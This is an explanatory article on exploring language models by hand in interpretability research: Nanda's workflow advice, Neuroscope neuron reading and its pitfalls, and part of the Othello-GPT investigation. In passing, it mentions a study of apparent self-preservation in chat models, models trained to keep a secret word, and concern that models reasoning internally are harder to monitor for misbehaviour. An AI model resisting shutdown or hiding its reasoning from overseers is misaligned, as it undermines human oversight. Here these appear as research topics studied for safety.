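# Playing with models by hand to build intuition in interpretability research

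## What the advice says, who gives it and why

Interpretability is the study of why AI models behave as they do. The field exists because nobody writes a modern language model line by line. Developers choose a design, feed it a huge amount of text and let an automatic procedure adjust billions of numbers until the model predicts that text well. The finished model may write good code, but its developers can't tell how it does so by reading the numbers.

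Many investigations in the field start informally, with a researcher typing sentences into the model, looking at some of the numbers inside it and making a few rough plots. Formal experiments come later, once the researcher has a hunch to test. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has for several years urged newcomers to start this way. Two researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have made a related case for looking closely before measuring, and they say more than Nanda does about when to trust a striking observation.

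### What there is to look at

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a series of layers then each read the vector at a token's position and add something to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

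Inside a layer, the attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The other part, the MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"), handles each token separately, and this is where the neurons are. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, define neurons as the hidden units of these MLP layers. In the simplest design a neuron multiplies each number in the incoming vector *x* by a fixed weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a function *f* that squashes negative values to roughly zero:

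*a* = *f*(*w* · *x* + *b*)

The result *a* is a single number, the neuron's activation on that token. The neuron then adds its own fixed vector, scaled by *a*, to the residual stream. More broadly, an activation is any number the model computes while processing an input, unlike the parameters (such as *w* and *b*), which stay the same from one input to the next.

Anyone who has the model's files can see all of these numbers. Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk, that researchers can see all the parameters and all the intermediate working but don't know what any of it means. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that uses these internals. Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. For instance, a researcher might change one word of a prompt and check whether the answer changes.

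Researchers do much of this exploration in notebooks, which Nanda calls a lifesaver. A notebook is a document that holds short blocks of code. The researcher runs a block, sees a number or chart appear beneath it, edits a line and runs it again. The model stays in memory between runs, so another try can take seconds.

### What Nanda advises

In a guide written around the turn of 2023, Nanda advised people entering the field to spend at least a third of their time writing code and playing with model internals. His main reason was speed, since a simple experiment on a small, trained model takes minutes, while experiments elsewhere in machine learning tend to take hours or days. He described his own workflow as a loop of running an experiment, plotting the data, staring at the plot, getting confused and thinking of more hypotheses. He also warned that the most common mistake of junior researchers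 is to give an elaborate explanation for something with a simple cause. His remedy was also a kind of play, making many small edits to the prompt to see which ones break the behaviour. In the same period he built Neuroscope, a website of "top examples", the texts on which a given neuron activates most strongly.

Nanda described his habits more fully in September 2023, in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*. Sometimes, he said, he has a guess about what is going on inside a model, works out what else should be true if the guess is right, and checks. When that goes suspiciously well, he gets nervous and tries to disprove his own result. At other times a system confuses him, so he plots things and follows his curiosity without much direction. He calls this "gaining surface area", meaning building up observations about a problem that can lead to ideas. He said this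 had been his most productive mode and that his biggest insights seemed to come from it. This is one researcher's recollection, and people remember successful explorations better than unsuccessful ones.

Nanda's interviewer pointed out a tension between his advice to start with hypotheses and his insistence, on another podcast, that researchers must be willing to be surprised. Nanda stood by both. People with no idea what to expect have trouble noticing when something is odd, he argued, and noticing oddities is among the most useful things a researcher can do. So he wants people to be able to come up with several explanations in five minutes, while assuming that all of them are probably wrong.

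One of his own findings shows what he means. He studied a small transformer whose only task was modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. He did not expect the model to use trigonometry, and a researcher testing a shortlist of ordinary ways to add would not have included it. The model represented each number as an angle, so adding two numbers meant combining two rotations, and sums past a full turn wrapped around automatically. To combine the rotations, it multiplied activations in line with identities such as cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

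In April 2025 Nanda divided the research process into four stages: ideation, exploration, understanding and distillation. In ideation, the researcher chooses a problem. During exploration they gather information and may have no hypothesis, only a broad question such as what changes in a language model when developers turn it into a chatbot. Understanding begins with a claim specific enough to be true or false, such as that chat models store a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. In distillation, the researcher writes up the work and adds any further evidence needed to persuade a sceptic.

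Separating exploration from understanding is mostly meant to help beginners. Nanda writes that junior researchers often get stuck early on because they think they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They believe they should already have a hypothesis and an obvious next step, and feel bad that they have neither. He tells them that this is normal and recommends a set of standard ways to get more information.

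The two stages also have different standards of evidence. While exploring, a researcher can spend an afternoon on a single prompt, and even believe something false for a while, as long as they keep moving and keep trying to disprove each belief as it forms. Nanda worries that people show too little imagination at this stage and settle on the first plausible explanation, when they should put most of their probability on "something I haven't thought of yet". Once they start testing, he expects quantitative evidence and active scepticism. He estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not sceptical enough.

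Nanda's guide *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, last updated in September 2025, gives the most direct version of the advice. In it, he writes that researchers should often begin an investigation by "just talking to the model" and watching how it behaves. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reader can often guess from that text how the model solves a problem. Carefully changing the prompt then shows which parts of the input matter, which is a causal test of sorts. Nanda rejects the idea that such methods lack rigour, arguing that they have uses and flaws like any other technique. He cites a project he supervised on apparent self-preservation in chat models, where the team started with simple black-box methods and never needed more complex ones.

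Playing with internals can be almost as simple. In one of his exercises for beginners, the beginner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through a small model such as GPT-2, and records the residual stream at a middle layer. Subtracting the average for the sad prompts from the average for the happy ones gives a "steering vector". Adding this vector to the residual stream while the model writes should raise the happiness ratings that another language model gives its replies. He also suggests reading through the dataset, or training a probe, a simple classifier that checks whether the activations carry a particular piece of information.

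Because exploration has no natural end, Nanda puts it on a clock.

| Situation | Nanda's rule |
|---|---|
| Experiments run quickly | Make a new plot every few minutes, or faster |
| The next experiment will take over 30 minutes | Stop first and think of quicker alternatives |
| Two hours without learning anything, in a practice project of one to five days | Change approach |
| Two or three approaches have failed, in the same kind of project | Feel free to pick another problem |
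| Five hours without learning anything new, in a longer project | Probably try a different approach |
| Two days without learning anything new, in a longer project | Seriously consider doing something else |

Nanda adds that working out what is happening, and what the plan should be, will often take more than half of a project. He had supervised more than twenty papers when he gave these rules of thumb, but he offers no data for them. They also depend on quick experiments. Someone who has to train a model overnight for every attempt cannot learn something every two hours, so he advises shrinking the experiment first, with a smaller model or less data.

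### What he has changed his mind about

Nanda has changed his advice about which models to play with more than his advice about how to play with them. In the early guide, he steered beginners to small models like GPT-2 and told them that anything much above six or seven billion parameters was not worth the trouble. Tiny models trained on a single algorithmic task, like the one that did modular addition, were an accepted subject then. In the 2025 guide, he lists them among the field's past fads and names his own work as an example. He argues that researchers now know such models are sometimes interpretable, and that the models are too artificial for more detailed findings to carry over to real ones.

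He now points beginners to open chat models, and his default in late 2025 was Alibaba's Qwen3 family. He also suggests models that another researcher, Bartosz Cywiński, trained to keep a secret word, which the beginner tries to extract by any available method. Another recommendation is Neuronpedia, a website where visitors can generate attribution graphs, diagrams that trace which internal features contributed to a model's output. The exercise he suggests there follows the two stages, with the beginner forming a hypothesis from the graph and then checking it by some other means, such as prompting.

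This stems from a larger disappointment. Nanda entered the field hoping that researchers might fully reverse-engineer a neural network, but he told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that this ambition had not worked out very well. Based on the evidence, he thinks models contain some high-level structure that people can understand, plus a very long tail of minor heuristics that they probably never will. If complete understanding is impossible, researchers have less reason to insist on studying internals, and a conversation with the model becomes as legitimate a tool as any other. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) made the change official for the DeepMind team on December 1, 2025.

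Nanda's team still left room for curiosity, but with closer supervision. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda described the team reading through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3, Google's model, just to see what was in them, and apparently finding a lot of weird stuff. The team picks a promising setting and lets people follow their interests, but aims to check in after two weeks. By then it wants an objective task for testing whether they have found anything true and useful. Otherwise, they try another approach or another problem.

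The talk also gives some evidence for treating exploration as a separate task. In 2024 the team worked mainly on sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that describe a model's activations as a short list of active "features". The researchers spent half a year trying to improve scores for how well the autoencoders reconstructed the model, and Nanda doubts that he learned much from it. Then they asked what the autoencoders were good for. They found that autoencoders were great at suggesting hypotheses when nobody knew what was going on in a system, but that probes and steering vectors did better when the researchers already had a concept in mind and wanted to detect or manipulate it. A single quality score would not have revealed this difference.

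In October 2026 Nanda argued publicly with Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, in a dispute that bears on how much anyone can learn by browsing neurons. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, and can therefore study networks directly. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), Nanda objects that this stretches the word "readable" too far. They disagree less about method. Nanda told The Inside View that he began making his YouTube videos, which now include hours of him doing research live, after seeing a video Cammarata had recorded of himself playing with a paper's interactive graphics.

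### The case from Anthropic

Before DeepMind, Nanda worked at Anthropic under Chris Olah, whom he credits with founding the field. In 2024 Olah and his colleague Adam Jermyn published *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, a short defence of research that relies on looking. They observe that young sciences often begin with things people see and only later learn what to count. Biologists had to discover cells before anyone could count white blood cells in a cancer study. They think interpretability is at this early stage, while most of its researchers trained in mature fields and brought those fields' instincts with them.

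They worry most about the instinct to fall back quickly on summary statistics. They illustrate this with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that the statistician Francis Anscombe constructed in 1973. Each has eleven points, an average *x* of 9, an average *y* of 7.5 and a correlation of about 0.82, but the four look very different when plotted. In one, the points are scattered loosely around a rising line, and in another they form a smooth arch. The third is a nearly perfect line with one stray point. In the last, ten points form a vertical column and the eleventh is far to the side.

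Anscombe's numbers were at least correct. In interpretability, a metric may also fail to track what it stands for, and then measuring it carefully only makes the error more convincing. Olah and Jermyn give an example from their own team at Anthropic, which was training sparse autoencoders with a new penalty based on tanh, a function that levels off for large inputs. The summary statistics looked very promising. The team realised that they were misleading only later, when people inspected the features.

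This resembles what happened at DeepMind in the same period, but the two groups drew different lessons. Olah and Jermyn want researchers to keep looking at the features, while Nanda wants a task with a clear outcome. The two remedies are compatible. Looking at the features can reveal that a metric measures the wrong thing, and a task can reveal that an appealing finding isn't useful.

Their other argument supports Nanda's exploration stage almost directly. A mature science can test hypotheses against each other because it has good reason to think the truth is among them. Physicists can design a gravitational-wave experiment to distinguish general relativity from a specific rival theory. But a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain why the Sun shines could have compared every available theory and still missed the answer, because nuclear physics did not exist yet. Olah and Jermyn think interpretability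 is in a position like that of the 1800s physicist. A single number can help researchers choose between two known hypotheses, but it carries too little information to help them think of one nobody has considered.

To tell whether a pattern is real, Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern so intricate that neither chance nor the measuring instrument could have produced it, so it must reflect something in the object. When Robert Hooke saw cells through his microscope in the seventeenth century, he needed no significance test, because a lens flare does not look like cells. Olah and Jermyn make the same claim for the weights that connect curve-detecting neurons in an early image model. They even say that such evidence survives cherry-picking, the practice of showing only the most convincing examples, since the cells would have been real even if Hooke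 had looked at hundreds of dull objects without reporting them.

That seems to conflict with Nanda's warning that an exciting result is more likely than usual to be false. Much of the conflict goes away once finding a pattern is separated from explaining it. By Olah and Jermyn's definition, the signal of structure shows that there is something to explain, "even if we don't understand it", but not what that something is. A researcher who notices an intricate pattern in a neuron's activations may conclude that the pattern is real, but that the neuron "detects sarcasm" is a hunch, and Nanda's suspicion applies to it in full.

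Even the weaker conclusion can fail, as an example from Olah and Jermyn shows. Saliency maps are images that highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. Some methods produce crisp, detailed maps, but most of that detail comes from the original picture and reveals little about the network. Researchers therefore have to ask whether the structure they see comes from the model or from the input. Language models raise the same problem, because their input text is already full of patterns. Olah and Jermyn concede more generally that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research.

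Their essay defends inspecting data and features closely but doesn't advise chatting with models, so it supports Nanda on exploration more than on his preferred first step. In a more recent statement from Anthropic, *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) raises a doubt about that step. He reports a growing concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will reveal less as models improve, because more of the work happens internally. His example is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

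Lindsey is writing about catching misbehaviour, where missing a case can have serious consequences. For someone who only wants a first hunch, talking to the model still takes little effort, even if it shows less than it used to. But researchers have less reason to stop there than they did in 2025, and looking inside the model by hand has become easier. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a method for reading out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. They released it with an interactive demo on Neuronpedia that runs on an open Qwen model.

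## Reading single neurons by hand with Neuroscope

Nanda built Neuroscope so that beginners could look inside a model without writing code. The site covers GPT-2 and a range of small models that he trained, some with only one layer. Every neuron in these models has a page showing the 20 examples from a large dataset that activate it most. Some neurons are odd, such as neuron 456 in one of the one-layer models, which activates on "the" after "love", apparently in the comments sections of arts and crafts blogs.

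A companion notebook lets the user type any text and see how strongly a chosen neuron activates on each token. Its default text is a list of the powers of ten. Choosing a neuron is hard for someone who doesn't know where to look, so *Interactive Layerscope*, a small project built on the notebook, charts every neuron in a layer at once.

Nanda calls reading top examples a "somewhat unreliable but useful technique". He likes it mainly because it can surprise people. A researcher who trains a probe to find a concept has already decided what to look for, while a random neuron's page may show something nobody would have thought to test.

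### What a neuron adds

Each neuron has two fixed vectors, w_in and w_out. If *r* is the residual stream at a token, the neuron adds this vector to it:

w_out · Act(w_in · *r*)

The activation function, Act, turns the weighted sum w_in · *r* into the neuron's activation, which then scales w_out. (The formula leaves out the constant *b* for simplicity.) Top examples show only which inputs make the activation high, so a researcher also has to study w_out to find out how the neuron affects the model's output.

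The formula works for GPT-2, where each activation depends only on that neuron's own sum. It does not hold for the many models on Neuroscope that use an activation function called SoLU. If *x* is the list of sums for all the neurons in a layer, SoLU computes

LayerNorm(*x* ⊙ softmax(*x*))

where ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. Softmax turns the sums into shares that add up to one, so a neuron's share shrinks when other neurons have large sums. LayerNorm then rescales the whole list. A neuron's output therefore depends on every other neuron in its layer.

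Researchers designed SoLU to make neurons easier to interpret, and measured success by how many neurons had a consistent pattern in their top examples. Nanda thinks these results showed that the neurons react strongly to those patterns, but were much weaker evidence that the neurons react to nothing else.

### From a guess to a test

Nanda's procedure starts with browsing. Once a page suggests a pattern, the researcher loads that neuron in the notebook and writes some texts that should activate it and some that should not. The aim is to prove the guess wrong. Next, the researcher takes a text that works and edits it:

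- delete words, or replace them with synonyms, opposites or loosely related words
- replace each token in turn with a random one, or add noise to its vector
- insert random tokens between the existing ones
- cut the text from the front, keeping only the last few tokens, to see how few the neuron needs

GPT-style models process text from left to right, so words after the token where the neuron activates cannot have affected the activation, however well they fit the pattern. Small edits can also change more than the researcher intended. Depending on the model, " Claire" with a leading space may be one token, while "Claire" without it is two. Nanda suggests splitting the text into tokens first, editing that list, and checking that each entry is still a single token.

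His example of how this can go wrong is a neuron that seems to detect the Eiffel Tower. The model receives the name as four tokens, " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower", and the neuron activates on the last one. The obvious description is that it checks for all four. But the first two and the last already identify the landmark, so the neuron might ignore "el" completely. The two descriptions make these predictions:

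| Edit | If the neuron needs all four tokens | If it ignores "el" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Active | Active |
| Delete "Eiffel" | Inactive | Inactive |
| Delete "Tower" | Inactive | Inactive |
| Delete everything before "Eiffel Tower" | Active | Active |
| Replace only "el" with another token | Inactive | Active |

Most people would try the three deletions and stop. All three results fit the obvious description, but they would be the same if the description were wrong. Only the last edit distinguishes these two possibilities, and a researcher who thinks in words rather than tokens is unlikely to try it. Nanda admits that the example is contrived and that it may be reasonable not to care about the difference, but he worries that the same kind of subtlety can hide larger mistakes.

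A similar problem arises with words that are split into several tokens. "Nappies" may be three tokens, "n", "app" and "ies". Some neurons late in a model seem to help finish a word the model has already selected. But a neuron that raises the probability of "ies" might respond only to "n" followed by "app". To distinguish these cases, the researcher has to change the words before "nappies" and see whether the neuron's activation changes.

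Nanda also warns that a description of a neuron can be too broad or too narrow. Someone might decide that a neuron detects cutlery when it only detects forks. Or, if most of the fiction in a dataset is romance, a neuron for fiction in general will look like a neuron for romance novels. Testing the neuron on varied texts helps catch both mistakes. A sentence about spoons would expose the first, and a passage from a detective story would expose the second.

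Tests written by hand cover only what the researcher thinks of, so Nanda lists stronger checks. One is ablation: setting the neuron's activation to zero on a text where it should be useful and measuring how much worse the model predicts. The researcher can also swap in the activation from an unrelated text. For a neuron in the last layer, multiplying its output weights, w_out, by the matrix that produces the model's output scores shows which next tokens the neuron favours. A neuron for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, should favour tokens that occur in such strings. This check can miss neurons that work by making wrong answers less likely.

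Researchers can also check a guess about what a neuron responds to by automatically detecting that feature in many texts and comparing the results with the neuron's activations. A short search pattern can find dates, grammar software can find the subject of a sentence, and a compiler can find the parts of a program. Nanda also suggested asking GPT-3, a strong model at the time. The comparison includes moderate and low activations, where the neuron may respond to something quite different from what its top examples show.

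### One neuron, three meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), the best-known warning about top examples, came out almost two years before Neuroscope. The researchers studied BERT, an earlier Google language model, which turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. They took this vector from BERT's final layer, at a special marker token that stands for the whole sentence. They call each of the 768 numbers a neuron, whereas the neurons on Neuroscope are hidden units of an MLP block, but they read their neurons the same way, by looking at top examples.

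In a dataset of Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs, such as one by Eric Clapton. A description based only on these sentences would have been clear but wrong. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while those from online novels described people pulling things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

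To find out how common this was, the team ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through BERT. They picked random neurons and, for comparison, random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of all 768 numbers. Two people looked at each set of ten sentences and noted any pattern. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or a random draw.

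| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| At random | 29 | 14% |

The top examples for a neuron clearly had something in common, but so did those for arbitrary mixtures of neurons. Finding a pattern therefore gave no reason to think that a neuron was a meaningful unit. The patterns also depended on the dataset, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

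Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. First, each dataset covers a narrow part of language, and BERT puts the datasets in regions of its vector space so separate that a simple classifier can usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. Second, BERT puts similar sentences close together within each region. If one sentence scores high in some direction, its neighbours probably will too, and the top ten will share a subject even if the direction means nothing. Third, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 in 25.

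The study found some real structure too. The team divided each dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, against 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed it in all four datasets, still far more than chance would produce. The words that showed the trend for the most neurons included "can", "is" and "was", which a reader would probably miss in a list of ten striking sentences.

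Nanda's explanation for the changing patterns is that a neuron may respond to several features, some more strongly than others, and a dataset contains only some of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron's activation reaches 5 on questions about songs, 3 on dates and 2 on objects coming out of pockets. Each dataset's top examples will show the strongest feature that occurs there, so they will be questions about songs in Quora, dates in Wikipedia and objects coming out of pockets in the novels.

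His partial remedy is to take top examples from the same mix of text that the model was trained on. This keeps an unusual dataset from skewing the result, but the strongest feature can still fill the top examples and hide the others. In the BERT study, the activations of the top ten sentences overlapped in only 38 percent of comparisons between two datasets. In the rest, a combined top ten would have contained examples from only one dataset. With the invented numbers, the reader would see only songs and wouldn't learn about the dates.

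*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) relies partly on this remedy. It studies neurons that predict a particular next token, using the Pile, a training dataset assembled from many smaller ones. Each set of top prompts contains text from at least two of these smaller datasets. This gives some protection, but the paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest activations came only from one kind of text. Nanda made finding the illusion an exercise for beginners. He had trained some of his small models on both web text and Python code, and he invited beginners to look for neurons that seem to have one clear meaning in web text and a different one in code.

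### Patterns in a network that has learned nothing

A pattern can hold across datasets and still reveal little about what a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. People read these features much as they read neurons, by looking at the examples that activate them most.

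The team used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the original models and on versions with random parameters. One random version kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and another randomised those too. As a control, they took the trained model and gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred.

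For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 features and had a language model write a description of each one from its top examples. They then gave the model texts with some tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. The score is the probability that a correctly marked text ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect description gives 1.

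Across a wide range of sizes and layers, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, while the control stayed near 0.5. Heap and colleagues plot the averages and also print the scores of 16 randomly chosen features for several versions of the largest model. In this small sample, the scores average about 0.85 for the trained model, 0.87 for the random one with trained embeddings and 0.49 for the control.

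Most of the random network's features were very simple. One, from the fully untrained version, activated on the word "vegetables" and scored 0.960. Another activated on the token "Stark", and its top examples included the town of Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. The language model described this feature as nouns for people or entities that have authority over something, though the examples had only the token in common.

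A random network can do this because the text itself is full of patterns. The word "vegetables" always enters the network as the same vector, and even random layers can preserve enough of that regularity for an autoencoder to find. When the control removes this regularity, the scores fall sharply. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers may strengthen such patterns, but they did not settle which effect matters more.

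They don't conclude that features from trained models are meaningless. Later-layer features in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the random models responded to only one or a few. Features that covered many different words and still fitted a single description appeared only with training. The smallest random models also scored relatively low. The study looked at autoencoder features in one family of models, so it doesn't measure how often people misread neurons.

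An untrained network can produce a convincing page of top examples that all contain the word "vegetables". Olah and Jermyn saw the same problem in saliency maps. A neuron that activates on many different words with a related meaning is better evidence of learning, especially if it keeps activating when the researcher replaces those words with synonyms. If an untrained copy of the model exists, as it does for Pythia, the researcher can also run the same texts through it and see whether the pattern appears there.

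### When the real pattern is missing from the list

Top examples can also make an interpretable neuron look like noise. Many current models, including the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, use gated neurons, which have two input vectors instead of one. In a common version called SwiGLU, each neuron adds

Swish(w_gate · *r*) · (w_in · *r*) · w_out

to the residual stream. Swish(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which is close to *z* for large positive numbers and slightly below zero for negative ones. The gate and the other input can each be positive or negative, so there are four combinations of signs, and a neuron may behave differently in each.

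Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built *GLUScope*, a Neuroscope-style website that lists the strongest examples for each combination separately. They ran OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on about 20 million tokens of text. One neuron they examined is in the last layer, and its output vector closely matches the token "again", so it should be involved in predicting that word.

| Gate | Other input | Effect on "again" | What the strongest examples show |
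|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Raises it | No obvious pattern |
| Positive | Negative | Lowers it | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Negative | Positive | Lowers it | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Negative | Raises it | "Again" is often the next word, or a plausible one, as after "once" |

The last row shows the clear pattern, and an ordinary list of top activations would have missed it. When both inputs are negative, the product is positive but small, because Swish never goes far below zero. The neuron's activation reached at most 1.58 in these cases, compared with 3.48 when both inputs were positive, so examples with positive inputs would have filled the top of the list. The top two were on "door", before "often", and on the end of "volcanoes", before "body". A reader of that list would probably have given up on the neuron. Adding a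 list of the most negative activations would not have helped, since those occur when the inputs have opposite signs.

The neuron also shows why it helps to read weights as well as examples. Gerstner and Schütze knew to look for "again" because they had already examined the output vector. But they also made a wrong prediction from the weights. Because the two input vectors are very similar, they expected both inputs to have the same sign most of the time. When they ran the model on text, they found that the gate was positive and the other input negative on 67.7 percent of tokens.

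### What replaced Neuroscope

Gerstner and Schütze credit Neuroscope as their main inspiration, but note that it shows little beyond top activations and has not kept up with newer models. Neuronpedia has taken over much of its role. It began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, combining data from Neuroscope and OpenAI. Neuronpedia was originally a word game in which players saw a neuron's top examples as clues, then submitted an explanation or voted for someone else's.

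The site soon moved away from neurons. In *Announcing Neuronpedia*, Lin and Bloom (2024) presented it as a platform for research on sparse autoencoders. They kept Nanda's recommended combination of a list to browse and a way to test it. They noted that top examples "can be misleading", so the site runs the models on its own servers and lets visitors try features on new text.

Neurons returned to Neuronpedia on November 9, 2026, when its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models, along with 1.3 million explanations from the community. The site now offers top activations, the output tokens each neuron promotes and live testing in one place, so a beginner can follow much of Nanda's procedure in a browser. The ready-made explanations save time, but readers see a guess before they have looked at the examples. A player of the original game raised this worry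 in 2023, asking whether seeing other people's answers straight away would cause confirmation bias.

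## A weekend with a model that plays Othello

The fullest record of Nanda exploring a model by hand is *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, from March 2023. He presents the results of about 20 hours' work, then goes back through his notes step by step, including the parts that led nowhere. He calls this narrative "somewhat stylised", so the work was probably messier.

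### The puzzle

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board. A player must place a disc so that it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received only the list of squares played, with no information about the board, colours or rules, and learned to predict the next move. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another model on data that excluded games opening on C5, one of the four possible first moves. That model made an illegal prediction only 0.02 percent of the time.

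To find out whether the model kept track of the board, the team trained probes on its activations. Each probe classified a square as black, white or empty. A linear probe scores each option with a weighted sum of the 512 numbers in the residual stream and picks the option with the highest score. Even at the best layer, linear probes got 20.4 percent of squares wrong. Non-linear probes, which have a hidden layer of their own, got only 1.7 percent wrong.

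A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations step by step until the non-linear probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. The model's predictions then largely switched to moves legal on the altered board.

These results bothered Nanda, who expected models to store features linearly, as directions in the residual stream, where a neuron's weighted sum can easily pick them up. If the model stored the board in a non-linear form, reverse-engineering models would be much harder than he had hoped. Alternatively, the model might have stored some simpler features linearly, and the non-linear probe might have computed which pieces were black or white from those. Olah had predicted the second explanation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, favoured the first.

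### From a whole game to one neuron

Nanda knew nothing about Othello, so he spent 30 to 60 minutes playing against a computer. He learned that a move can flip discs far away, often diagonally, and that a disc may change colour many times in a game. He then ran the model on 100 games, saved the activations and wrote code to draw the boards.

He had no clear next step, so he started with the output, using a method called direct logit attribution. A logit is the score the model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. Ignoring a final rescaling, the logit for a move is the product of the residual stream and a fixed vector *u* for that move. It therefore splits into separate contributions from the initial token vector *e* and from what the layers add, *o*₁, *o*₂ and so on:

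*u* · (*e* + *o*₁ + *o*₂ + …) = *u* · *e* + *u* · *o*₁ + *u* · *o*₂ + …

The largest contributions came from the MLP blocks in layers 5 and 6 and the attention part of layer 7, counting layers from zero. The method measures only direct effects, so it misses cases where a component matters because a later layer uses its output.

Nanda also looked at the attention heads, the separate attention units in each layer, and saw that some attended only to every other move. This was his first clue, but he didn't recognise it at the time.

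Next he tried activation patching, which involves running the model on two inputs that differ in one detail, copying an activation from one run into the other and checking how the output changes. Because the inputs are otherwise the same, this isolates the parts of the model that respond to that detail. This is awkward in Othello because changing an early move can make later ones illegal. Nanda gave up on finding a principled solution. He took the first 30 moves of one game and changed only the last, from H0 to G0 (his squares run from A0 to H7), which meant C0 was no longer a legal next move.

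He then looked for the parts of the model that registered that C0 had become illegal. He copied activations from the original run into the altered one and measured how much of C0's original score this restored. The MLP blocks in layers 0, 5 and 6 had large effects. The model has about 16,000 neurons, too many to patch one by one, so he tried those whose activations differed most between the two runs. Patching neuron 1393 in layer 5 (L5N1393) alone restored 75 percent of the effect.

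In the opposite test, he copied single neurons from the altered run into the original. None turned out to be necessary, not even L5N1393, which could restore most of the score in this game. Li's team had trained the model with dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training and so encourages the model to develop backups.

Nanda then looked at the 30 positions that activated the neuron most. He felt he ought to search tens of thousands of games, but settled for the 50 he had already run, about 3,000 moves. In some of the 30 positions D1 was black and E2 was white, while in others the colours were reversed. The neuron also tended to activate on every second move, on odd moves in some games and even moves in others. He multiplied the boards by +1 and −1 on alternate turns, so that they showed whose disc was on each square instead of its colour. In all 30 positions, D1 held the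 opponent's disc and E2 held one belonging to the player about to move.

C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so a player who has E2 can trap a disc on D1 by playing C0. The neuron seemed to detect one specific reason C0 was legal. A few other neurons made more sense on the recoloured boards. Nanda wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based".

### Why the linear probe failed

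Nanda suspected that the model stores each disc as "mine" or "theirs" instead of "black" or "white". This suits Othello, because the rules are the same for both players. If every disc changes colour, black's legal moves become white's.

For an occupied square, let *m* be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. If the model stores both numbers linearly, a linear probe for colour can only compute a score of the form *am* + *bt* + *k*, where *a*, *b* and *k* are constants.

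| Turn | Owner of the disc | *m* | *t* | Colour | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player to move | +1 | +1 | Black | *a* + *b* + *k* |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | Black | −*a* − *b* + *k* |
| Black | Opponent | −1 | +1 | White | −*a* + *b* + *k* |
| White | Player to move | +1 | −1 | White | *a* − *b* + *k* |

The probe cannot tell the colours apart, because it would have to give both black discs higher scores than both white ones, and each pair's scores add up to 2*k*. The colour depends on the product of *m* and *t*, which a weighted sum cannot compute. A non-linear probe can, and Nanda suspects that Li's did. If the labels are "mine" and "theirs", the probe needs only *m*, so a linear one is enough.

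### Testing the hunch

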